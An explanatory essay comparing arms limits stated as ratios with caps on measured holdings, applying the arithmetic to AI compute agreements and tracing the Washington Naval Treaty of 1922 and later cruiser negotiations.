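# Arms limits stated as a ratio to a rival or as a cap on measured holdings, from warships to AI compute

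## What a limit on arms or compute has to specify

A numerical arms limit sets how much of a weapon, or of something that weapons depend on, a state may have. Most such limits are in treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the proportion 5:5:3. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on numbers for missiles and bombers and, together with their allies, for tanks. In the 2020s officials and researchers began to apply the same approach to the computer chips used for artificial intelligence. As of late 2026 no treaty limits those chips, and there are only export rules that the United States wrote on its own and some draft treaties by researchers.

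The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines compute as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and deploy AI systems. In practice, the argument over limiting it is mostly about chips and how their owners use them.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes arms control as regulation with no outside authority to force compliance, so that states rely on reciprocity, and it lists clear lines among the conditions for success. Numbers help make those lines clear. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a quantitative cap prevents disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. But parties that agree on a number must still agree on what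 they are counting, what each of them has at the start, which items count and for how much, and whether the number should change as technology advances.

### The unit, the baseline and the counting rule

A limit has to specify its unit, such as ships, tons of ships, missiles or chips, and whether it applies to a state's total or to a single item. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. Similarly, a limit on the size of a single AI training run does not by itself restrict how many runs a country can do just below that size.

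A limit on AI can be set in many different units. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of hardware that could verify or enforce rules on AI chips, considers caps on a model's size, its training data, the arithmetic used to train it, the total compute in data centres, and the finished model's capabilities in tests. Most treaty proposals rely on controlling hardware, mainly because inspectors can find chips and customs officers can stop them, which nobody can do with an algorithm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rests much of its case for controlling compute on this difference, and adds that the compute behind a model correlates at over 95% with its performance on standard benchmarks. That correlation describes existing models and doesn't show that future models will need as much compute to perform equally well.

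When the limited items differ in power, the parties also need a formula that converts them into one comparable number. For example, ten old chips may be much slower than ten new ones, even though the count is the same.

The baseline is the count of what each party has when the limit begins. Nobody has a complete count for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but that the facilities it could identify housed only 15% of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller firms and unidentified owners. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked for large sites, so inspectors with a right of entry should do better. *Mechanisms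 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that states declare their chips, that inspectors count them and install cameras, and that the chips themselves be tracked from then on. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a covert building may be hard to detect.

Counting rules decide which items count toward a limit, and for how much. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a "training run" includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on extra data), so a developer cannot escape the limits by calling the work something else. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Without that rule, a company could connect two small rooms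 of chips by cable and report them as separate clusters.

### The forms of the number, with an invented example

Party A holds a and party B holds b, both in the agreed unit, and a₀ and b₀ are their holdings on a date the parties choose.

A ratio limit holds B to a fraction r of A's holdings:

b ≤ r × a

A ratio limit allows side B to hold r times as much as side A. The ratio is floating if the parties apply r continuously, so that B's allowance rises and falls with A's holdings. It is fixed if they apply r once to set two absolute limits, N for A and r × N for B, which do not change whatever either side does afterwards.

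A holdings cap holds each party to its own count on the set date, or to a number derived from that count. In its plainest version, a freeze, the limit equals the count:

a ≤ a₀ and b ≤ b₀

An equal ceiling is the same maximum C for everyone, whatever each has at the start:

a ≤ C and b ≤ C

Now take an invented case in which A has 100 units and B has 10.

| Rule | At once | After A doubles, or tries to |
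|---|---|---|
| Floating ratio of 1:10 | A has 100 and no limit; B may have 10 | A has 200; B may have 20 |
| Freeze | A may have 100; B may have 10 | A's extra units break the rule; the limits stay at 100 and 10 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | A may have 100; B may have 100 | A's extra units break the rule; B may still build up to 100 |

The floating ratio binds only B. If A doubles its holdings from 100 units to 200, B's allowance doubles from 10 to 20, but the gap between them widens from 90 units to 180. If A instead cuts its holdings to 50, B would have to give up five of its ten units. A's decisions therefore set B's allowance, and B needs a current count of A's holdings to know what it may build.

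Under the freeze, the ratio stays at 10:1 for as long as both sides keep their full allowance. A government that accepts a freeze therefore accepts the starting ratio b₀/a₀, even though the rule doesn't state it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington suggested in *Arms Races* (1958) that a state that expresses its armaments goal in absolute terms is more likely to be hiding from its rivals the "true relative superiority" it wants. He was writing about national programmes, but the same arithmetic applies to treaties.

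A fixed ratio of 1:10 with N at 100 gives the same limits as the freeze. The two forms differ when negotiators choose a ratio other than the current one. For example, limits of 100 and 60 would let B grow sixfold but no further.

The equal ceiling of 100 units stops A from growing and lets B add 90. B can close the whole gap without breaking any rule, as fast as its factories allow. At ten units a year, that would take nine years. The level of the ceiling matters as much as its equality. A ceiling of 500 would constrain neither party for now, while a ceiling of 50 would force A to scrap half its holdings and still let B grow to five times its current size.

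All these rules limit a stock, which is everything a party has at a given moment. A rule can also limit a flow, which is what a party adds in a given period. If A starts with 100 units and B with 10, and each adds ten a year, then after five years A has 150 and B has 60. The ratio has fallen from 10:1 to 2.5:1, but the gap is still 90 units. B has gained on A only if the outcome of a war depends on the ratio between their holdings rather than the difference.

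### Measuring compute: FLOP, TPP, H100-equivalents and weights

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with total FLOP because people often write it as FLOPS. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that a machine running for a day at one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ operations per second) performs 86,400 petaFLOP, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

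The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, one such chip performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which their draft would ban training, therefore takes about 281,000 chip-hours. Ten thousand H100s could finish it in 28 hours, while sixteen would need two years. Actual runs would take longer because chips do not always work at their peak. A limit on chips can therefore back up a limit on training, since a large secret run becomes impractically slow if nobody may gather more than a few chips without supervision. Scher and Thiergart would have data centres keep accounts in chip-hours and show that too few hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.

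Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure in US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the legal formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry customarily counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The H100 scores 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, the same as one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so halving the precision to double the speed doesn't change the score. The exporter must use the highest speed theoretically possible and, if the chip works at several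 bit lengths, the one that gives the highest score. The exporter leaves out any extra speed the chip gains on sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zeros.

TPP and the H100-equivalent both measure only speed. Chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with one another. Scher and colleagues accept this simplification because they judge speed to matter most, though their definition of a cluster also includes a limit on memory.

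Training a model repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of its network and do much to determine what it produces. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. They are saved in a file, which the developer of an open-weight model puts online for anyone to download. A cap on chips limits a stock that a state can buy, lose or scrap, while a cap on training limits the compute used during a run. Neither restricts copies of the weights, which remain after the run ends. A country that has never trained a large model can therefore still run one if it has the file and enough chips.

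### What growth does to the number

A count of AI chips goes out of date faster than a count of warships, which took years to build. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. If output keeps doubling at that rate, each ten months adds about as many chips as all earlier production, so a baseline ten months old misses roughly half of the chips that exist (ignoring those that have worn out). Negotiators who spend a year on a freeze would have to choose between an old count, which would force everyone to scrap chips, and a new one, which would favor whoever bought the most during the talks.

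A fixed limit in FLOP has a different weakness. It permits more capable models from year to year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less training compute. Partly to leave a buffer against this, Scher and colleagues set their limit at a third of the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art as of August 2025. They would also restrict research on algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement gets harder too. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more actors can commit one, and they can use smaller buildings that are harder to tell from ordinary ones.

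The measure used in a limit can also become outdated. US export rules once rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that four departments concluded the formula could not keep up with computer design. It ranked systems built from cheap, widely available processors alongside specially ordered supercomputers that mattered far more to national security. A treaty that specified such a formula would need an amendment to replace it, and the party that gained from the old formula would have little reason to agree.

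### Why states prefer one form to another

Huntington held that an arms race reflects two states' disagreement over the proper balance of power between them. Much of that disagreement resurfaces when they argue over whether to state a limit as a ratio or as a cap.

The choice of limit is partly about status. A 1:10 ratio writes B's inferiority to A into the treaty. A freeze can leave B just as weak without putting that in the text, and an equal ceiling gives B formal equality long before it has as many warships or as much compute as A. A government that could never defend the ratio at home might sign a freeze or an equal ceiling.

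The ranking changes if the limits are judged by security. Suppose, in the same invented case, that an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least twice the defender's arms. B is then safe against A's 100 units if it has more than 50. The freeze leaves B exposed. The ceiling lets B build enough to be safe, but so would a fixed ratio of 3:5, which would allow it 60 units, so B has no military need for full equality. The margin a state wants also depends on whom it fears. Huntington traced Britain's two-power standard, the policy of keeping a navy as strong as the next two combined, to specific threats, although it looks like an abstract rule.

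The type of limit also affects how precisely inspectors must count. Suppose they cannot tell whether B has 10 units or 20. Under a floating ratio of 1:10, they cannot say whether B is in breach. Under a freeze, the limit itself is uncertain, because B's allowance is whatever inspectors decide it had at the initial count. B therefore has a reason to overstate its holdings at that count and understate them afterward. Under an equal ceiling of 100, the uncertainty hardly matters until B's holdings approach 100.

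## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: a ratio drawn from existing fleets

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best-known arms limit negotiated as a ratio. It came from a conference held in Washington from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. According to historian Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) in 1914-1918-online, the United States and Japan continued their large wartime shipbuilding programmes after the war. Britain had to try to match them, and the race heavily burdened all three countries' budgets.

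Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, put forward a complete plan on the first day of the conference, and both his speech and the plan are in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He proposed that for at least ten years nobody should build a new capital ship, meaning a battleship or a battle cruiser (a faster type with guns of similar size). The three powers would also scrap all the capital ships they were building and many of their older ones. The United States would give up fifteen new ships, after spending more than $330 million on its building programme. Britain would give up 583,375 tons and Japan about 449,000 tons.

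The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. After the ten years, the powers could replace ageing ships up to 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. The ratio was fixed, so Japan's allowance would have stayed at 300,000 tons even if the United States had later sunk half its fleet.

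### Existing strength

Hughes told the conference that every nation was equally free to compete and could justify what it built. He said the powers would never finish if they argued about what each needed, so he proposed starting from their existing fleets.

The Japanese delegation accepted the plan in principle but asked for a higher ratio. The press quoted its head, Baron Kato Tomosaburo, an admiral and Japan's navy minister, as wanting "slightly greater than 60 percent" of the larger navies' tonnage, and perhaps near equality in purely defensive ships. Hughes answered through his ambassador in Tokyo. "We have not selected a ratio for Japan," he wrote in the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He said the United States had simply taken existing strength, which gave a ratio closer to 10:5 than to 10:6, so 10:6 was already generous.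 He argued that a higher figure based on general assumptions about national needs would mean a return to competitive building.

This was a strong negotiating argument, because a government can always discover new needs, whereas its battleships are hard to hide and appear in published lists. But the count depended on how the experts treated unfinished ships. Hughes's experts measured only the tonnage of capital ships, and they included ships under construction in proportion to the work already done. Under such a rule, a 40,000-ton battleship that is 60 percent complete adds 24,000 tons to its owner's total. The United States had fifteen new ships on the way, some of them between 60 and more than 80 percent complete. Japan had seven, and for two of those it had only assembled some material. The rule therefore helped the United States much more than Japan.

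Nakatani reports that Japan's delegates put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. The American and Japanese figures can be roughly checked against the official lists. The United States was to keep eighteen ships of 500,650 tons in total and scrap older ones of 227,740 tons, so it had about 728,000 tons of finished ships. The same sum for Japan gives about 427,000 tons, or 59 percent of the American figure, rising to about 461,000 tons, or 63 percent, if the nearly finished battleship Mutsu is included. Both Japanese sums are slightly low because they leave out an older battleship, the Settsu. On finished ships alone, Japan was well above the 50 percent that Hughes claimed to have found. The lists do not obviously yield 70.5 either, so the Japanese experts must have made some further choice about what to include.

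The American and Japanese navies had also settled on their ratios before anyone compared the fleets in Washington. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, writes that American naval officers after the First World War wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and at least one and two-thirds the size of Japan's, a ratio of 5:5:3. The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, at first proposed to let the American and British battle fleets grow to a million tons each and Japan's to 600,000. Hughes found these figures far too high, and his advisers drew up a "stop now" plan that cut the totals by about half but kept the proportion. Kato told Hughes that Japanese experts had worked out their ratio of 10:10:7 some time earlier in Tokyo.

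The United States presented a number its navy already wanted as if it were a measurement. Hughes himself wrote in a telegram that the count pointed to a figure nearer 50 percent and that he had offered 60. Existing strength gave him a range of figures he could defend, and he chose one of them.

### Why sixty percent and not seventy

According to Nakatani, the Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own bases. The US Navy's assessment was much the same, so the American delegation held out for 60 percent. Better analysis could not settle the dispute, because the two sides agreed on the analysis and each wanted a ratio that would let it win.

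In its simplest form, the reasoning was that an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific to fight, and naval planners commonly assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as the Japanese one, just below that threshold. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as large, above the threshold.

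A mathematical rule makes the gap look wider still. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published it during the First World War. Take two fleets of equally good ships, A and B in number, and suppose that each ship puts enemy ships out of action at a steady rate k. Each fleet then shrinks in proportion to the number of ships firing at it:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

So A² and B² both fall at the rate 2kAB, and their difference, A² − B², stays constant until one fleet is destroyed. A fleet's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the square of its number of ships. A fleet with 60 percent of the enemy's ships has 0.6², or 0.36, of the enemy's strength, while a fleet with 70 percent has 0.49. Going from 60 to 70 percent makes the weaker fleet over a third stronger.

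Under the square rule, if 100 American ships fought 60 Japanese ships to the end, the United States would have √(100² − 60²), or 80, ships left. Against 70 Japanese ships it would have 71 left. Japan loses both battles, so the rule alone does not explain why 70 percent should be enough. But if the Americans arrive in two groups of 50, a Japanese fleet of 70 destroys the first group and still has 49 ships to meet the second, which is almost an even match. A fleet of 60 also beats the first group, but has only 33 ships left and loses to the second, which keeps 37. A defender who can fight the two halves separately breaks even at 1/√2, or 70.7 percent, of the attacker's strength. This calculation shows how a defender near that size could hope to win, though nothing suggests that Tokyo reached its figure this way.

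The rule rests on assumptions that real battles seldom satisfy. It assumes that every ship is in range of the enemy and can switch to a new target as soon as it destroys the last. In a long line of battleships, with smoke and poor light, many ships cannot see a target. If the battle breaks up into duels between single ships, strength is proportional to the number of ships, and the two ratios differ only as much as 0.6 and 0.7 do. The rule also assumes that both sides fight to the finish. At Jutland in 1916, the largest battleship action of the First World War, the British fleet outnumbered the German fleet but lost more ships and men, and most of the German fleet got home.

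The result also depends on which ratio is squared. The treaty limited tonnage, but counting ships gives a different ratio. Japan ended up with ten capital ships to America's eighteen, or 56 percent, which squares to 0.31. Better ships can make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be much better. At 60 percent of American numbers, each Japanese ship would have to be 2.8 times as effective as an American one to make the fleets equal, and at 70 percent, twice as effective. The rule also describes one great battle between whole fleets, which Japanese officers did expect. *Influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan* (2020) traces this expectation to the American strategist Mahan, whose ideas about fleet action shaped Japan's building programmes. But the United States also had an Atlantic coast, and the General Board wanted to be ready to fight Britain there. If a quarter of the American fleet stayed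 in the Atlantic, a Japanese fleet at 60 percent of the American total would face odds of only 75 to 60.

Both staffs planned with much the same assumptions, and an admiral who believed them still had good reason to care about ten percentage points. But the calculation was much less exact than either side implied by insisting on its number.

### The battleship Mutsu

The hardest bargaining was over one ship, the Mutsu. Under Hughes's plan, the powers would keep most of their modern finished ships and scrap the unfinished ones, so it mattered whether a ship counted as finished. Hughes listed the Mutsu among the seven new ships that Japan would give up and described it as "launched", which means only that the hull was afloat.

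Within a week, Japanese newspapers were objecting that the navy had already commissioned the Mutsu, according to a wire report in *The Naval Ratio*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. At the beginning of December, Kato gave a fuller account to Hughes and to Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record of 1936, includes the minutes. Kato said that the Mutsu had been practically complete for some months, had steamed 500 miles under her own power, and had been commissioned two days earlier. If he was right about the date, the newspapers were wrong in November. But a ship that has steamed 500 miles is much closer to a finished battleship than to a hull, so Hughes's label was also misleading.

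Kato also said he could not justify scrapping such a ship to the Japanese public, least of all together with a 60 percent ratio.

The delegates cared about what they called efficiency as well as tonnage, so Hughes could not simply let Japan swap the Mutsu for an older ship and leave everything else alone. The naval history website Navy General Board (unrelated to the American committee of the same name) follows the talks day by day from the minutes. In its account, the original plan left each power with one very recent ship: the Hood for Britain, the Maryland for the United States and the Nagato for Japan. With the Mutsu, Japan would have two ships of the latest design, which took account of the lessons of Jutland.

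On 12 December Hughes said that if Japan kept the Mutsu, Britain and the United States would have to build. The next day he proposed that the United States finish two battleships it had planned to scrap. Balfour objected that Britain had no comparable ship, since its designers had drawn up the Hood before Jutland and altered her afterwards. He asked for two ships of a new and very large British design and offered to scrap more old ones in return. Kato was willing to agree without instructions from Tokyo. Hughes refused because ships of that size would upset the balance between Britain and the United States, and he insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons per ship. Balfour gave way on the evening of 14 December.

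In the final exchange Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up the Settsu. The United States could finish two ships of the West Virginia class, after which it had to scrap the North Dakota and the Delaware. Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons and then had to scrap four older ones. The ceilings for future replacement rose by 5 percent, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 tons for Japan, so the ratio did not change.

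Austen Chamberlain defended the result in the House of Commons in May 1922, saying that Japan's second modern ship had disturbed the equilibrium of the American scheme and that Britain had to build two ships if the agreed ratios were to hold (Hansard, 1922). New building was an odd outcome for a treaty whose central idea was a ten-year halt, but it followed from the use of a ratio. When one party wins an exception to a ratio, the others can claim a matching increase, as they did here, whereas under a cap they can demand that it stay an exception.

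Britain also got credit for giving up ships it had not built. According to the Navy General Board account, London formalised its orders for four giant capital ships a few weeks before the conference only to have something to trade, and the British Treasury never intended to pay for them. Hughes still counted their 172,000 tons in his total of what Britain would sacrifice.

### The ban on new Pacific fortifications

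Japan accepted 60 percent partly in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Kato suggested in the same talks that the powers stop fortifying their islands there. He said that news of American construction on the islands always alarmed the Japanese public, and that it would help him if the United States agreed not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and other islands as they were.

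Hughes at first doubted that the American public would accept limits on the country's right to fortify its own possessions. According to Pell, his first idea was that either country would give notice before it built fortifications, and the other could then withdraw from the whole naval agreement. He later agreed to consider a freeze if Japan accepted both the American naval proposal and a wider Pacific treaty with Britain and France that would replace Japan's alliance with Britain.

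The freeze became Article XIX of the treaty, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* under the title *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The three powers promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the listed territories, expand warship repair facilities there, or strengthen coastal defences. They could still replace worn-out equipment. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, and several Japanese islands, including Formosa and the Bonins. Hawaii was exempt, although Kato had asked to include it. Australia, New Zealand, and the islands near the coasts of Canada, the United States and Panama were also exempt. The British clause applied only to places east of 110°E, which excluded Singapore.

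Like the ratio, Article XIX's ban on new fortifications and bases affected the relative strength of the American and Japanese fleets when they met in battle. Under the square rule, fleets of equally capable ships are evenly matched when equal numbers reach the battle. If Japan's fleet were 70 percent the size of the American fleet, the Americans would have to lose 30 percent of their strength crossing the Pacific for the two to be even. At 60 percent, they would have to lose 40 percent. A fleet without dockyards or defended harbours west of Hawaii would lose more ships to breakdowns, submarines and the need to guard its supplies. No formula gives the size of these extra losses, so nobody can say whether the ban was worth exactly ten percentage points to Japan. But it gave Japan some of the security it had wanted from a larger fleet, without reducing the number of ships Japan could keep.

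How much the United States gave up is also uncertain. The General Board opposed the ban because it regarded bases in Guam and the Philippines as essential for any advance across the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes gave up little in practice, since he rightly expected that Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime, but that the net effect was to leave Japan dominant in the western Pacific. When American officers reviewed the matter in 1936, General Stanley Embick told Pell's meeting that the army thought the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the islands for 38 years and had still not fortified them.

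### What Hughes knew from Japanese telegrams

Hughes also knew part of Japan's negotiating position, because a small American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. Yardley described this in *The American Black Chamber* (1931), where he printed a message of 28 November 1921. In it, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 10:6.5 if they could not get 10:7. If they had to, they could accept 10:6, provided they obtained a guarantee about Pacific defences.

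The dates suggest that code-breaking did less to win the ratio for the United States than the story has led people to believe. Hughes had called 10:6 essential in his telegram to Tokyo before the intercepted message was sent. He also had ordinary diplomatic reporting. In early December the US ambassador, Warren, reported in the telegram *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Japan's foreign minister was ready to yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement on the Pacific that included fortifications. An informant had told Warren that members of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, understood that their government would not insist on 70 percent. Hughes learned from the intercepts, somewhat earlier and with more certainty, that he risked little by waiting. They may also have shown him what to concede, since the message named the concession that became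 Article XIX, but Kato raised that idea openly within days.

### The limits and the definition of a ton

The articles of the treaty contain no ratio. They give each power a tonnage, and readers had to do the division themselves. The powers first kept a named list of ships. The ceilings applied to replacements, and apart from a few exceptions nobody could start a replacement until November 1931. This produced two sets of numbers:

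| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Tonnage after the Mutsu exchanges | Ceiling for replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,850 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 558,950 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | no exchange | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | no exchange | 175,000 |

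On these figures, Japan began with 60 percent of the American tonnage but dropped to 57 percent once the two American ships were ready. Britain had 16 percent more than the United States at first and 6 percent more later. The exact 5:5:3 ratio was a target for the replacement fleets of the 1930s and 1940s. For its first decade, the treaty worked more like a cap on holdings, with a list of named ships.

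A limit in tons also requires a definition of a ship's weight, because a warship weighs much less empty than loaded. The negotiators introduced standard displacement, the weight in tons of 2,240 pounds of a complete ship with its crew, guns, ammunition, food and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Because fuel didn't count, a navy with long distances to cover could give its ships more of it without using up its allowance.

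The powers exempted existing ships from the standard definition of tonnage and let each country measure them in its own way. This avoided a dispute in 1922 but led to one at a naval conference in Geneva in 1927. According to Braisted, the British disclosed there that they had listed their battleships in "legend" tons, an older British measure, and that the fleet came to about 604,000 tons under the standard definition. American officers concluded that the real ratio was nearer 6:5:3 than 5:5:3. The ships were the same ones Britain had declared in 1922, and it had broken no rule.

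The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each power had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement, when it laid the keel and what the finished ship weighed. To limit how far a power could improve its old ships, the negotiators also banned most changes to their guns and side armour, but allowed up to 3,000 tons of added protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States and Britain then argued bitterly over whether the United States could raise the elevation of some of its guns to extend their range.

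### France, Italy and the ships without a ratio

Hughes left France and Italy out of his opening plan, arguing that the war had affected their existing strength in exceptional ways. Measuring what they had in 1921 would have punished them for wartime losses and for ships they had not built. The French delegates first asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships and ended with 175,000. A cable report in Papers Past shows that Italy wanted a navy as large as France's and a limit as low as possible. France already had about a fifth more tonnage than Italy, but both received the same ceiling, so existing strength did not decide the ratio between them.

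The limits on aircraft carriers did not reflect existing strength either. The three largest powers had hardly any carriers, and the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental. They reused the 5:5:3 battleship ratio, which gave Britain and the United States 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000. France and Italy received 60,000 tons each, a much larger share of the British figure than they had in battleships.

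France accepted its low battleship limit but refused to limit submarines, which it wanted as compensation for having fewer battleships, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. Britain had wanted to abolish submarines. When this failed, the British delegation refused to accept a limit on other types of craft while submarines existed, according to an official report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Hughes had proposed limiting Britain and the United States to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each and Japan to 270,000, with submarines in the same proportion. The treaty included none of these totals. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but any power could build as many cruisers as it liked.

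This gave the powers a reason to build at once. An American article from about 1922, held in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, reported that Japan was building many ships of the unrestricted types. It warned that Japan would have an overwhelming share if the next conference again used "existing strength". Hughes had avoided such a rush with battleships by unexpectedly proposing an immediate stop to building, but that surprise could work only once.

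### How historians judge the treaty

Opinions of the conference have changed with events. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May recalls that commentators in the 1920s praised Hughes's boldness, and that many treated the conference as wishful thinking after the naval race resumed in the 1930s. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote the first serious history of the conference in 1940, thought it had prevented an arms race but had left too much to good will, and that the democracies had been slow to give up hope. Later historians, including Thomas Buckley and Roger Dingman, put more weight on domestic politics in each country.

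Goldstein and Maurer credit the conference with stopping a race in very large battleships, but also blame it for the slow rearmament of Britain and the United States in the 1930s. That criticism concerns the size of the limits and the long building halt. It would apply just as well to an equal ceiling at the same level, so it is little help in judging whether 5:5:3 was a good ratio. The political scientist Hedley Bull, whom May cites, argued that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged the navies to work on aircraft carriers and submarines, though the treaty also set a generous ceiling on carriers.

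Historians disagree less than the delegates did about who gained. Nakatani thinks Britain had the weakest bargaining position, since it gave up a larger fleet for equality with the United States, but acted sensibly, because it could only have come third in an open race. He considers the plan harshest on Japan. The opposing argument is that the ban on fortifications left Japan the strongest power in its own waters. Both can be right, because Japan's relative position at sea depended on where the fleets would meet. An open race would also have been dangerous for Japan, which had far less money than the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* stresses that Kato saw this and valued the treaty because it limited the American fleet as well as his own.

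Many of Kato's officers opposed the exchange, but he overruled their protests in Washington, citing Japan's finances and its relations with the United States. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to show how opposition to arms limitation then grew within the navy, above all on the Naval General Staff, until it broke into open conflict in the early 1930s. The treaty ran until the end of 1936 and allowed any power to leave on two years' notice, which Japan later gave.

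## The London naval conferences: comparing unlike cruisers, and Japan's rejection of the ratio

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies turned to building them after 1922. Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping. Navies soon treated the permitted maximum, 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, as the standard design. In 1927 Time magazine called the result a new type of "super-cruiser". According to Braisted, the British Empire was then building thirteen of them and Japan had eight under construction or planned, while the United States had laid down only two of the eight that Congress authorised in 1924.

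### Geneva, 1927: equal tonnage for different fleets

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed away. The Americans proposed to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to all three classes, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for Britain and the United States and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British asked for at least seventy cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, calculated that these would total about 600,000 tons.

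Geography explains much of the difference. Britain had trade routes all over the world to patrol and bases along them, so it wanted many ships and could accept small ones with a short range. The United States had few bases in the Pacific and had promised at Washington not to build more in its western part, so its navy wanted large ships that could sail far without support. Time's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the Americans could accept either the high total Britain wanted or the low one Japan wanted. But they would not let the British divide cruisers into two classes and restrict the heavy one.

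Jones eventually conceded a ceiling of 400,000 tons and assumed that the United States would use 250,000 of it for twenty-five heavy cruisers. If Britain matched those twenty-five, it would have 150,000 tons left for another twenty-five ships of 6,000 tons. The total of fifty cruisers was twenty fewer than the British said they needed. If Britain built only the smaller ships, it could have sixty-six, but the American heavy cruisers would outgun them all. The Americans worried that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships as they did that could be converted into cruisers. A converted liner was a more serious opponent for a small cruiser than for a large one.

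The meeting broke up without a treaty. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, poor preparation and bad temper were also to blame, and no president or prime minister had staked his reputation on success. Congress responded in February 1929 by authorising fifteen more heavy cruisers, which brought the number built, building or authorised to twenty-three. Britain and France had meanwhile worked out a plan to limit cruisers with eight-inch guns but not those with six-inch guns. Jones objected that this would "close the spigot and leave the bunghole open", since Britain could keep building the type it preferred.

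### The search for a yardstick

Cruisers of the same tonnage could differ in military value. In April 1929 Hugh Gibson, the US representative on a League of Nations disarmament commission, suggested a formula that would account for a ship's age and guns as well as its weight. With this formula, which became known as the yardstick, a treaty could give Britain and the United States equal totals in adjusted tons, and Britain could take its share in many small or old ships.

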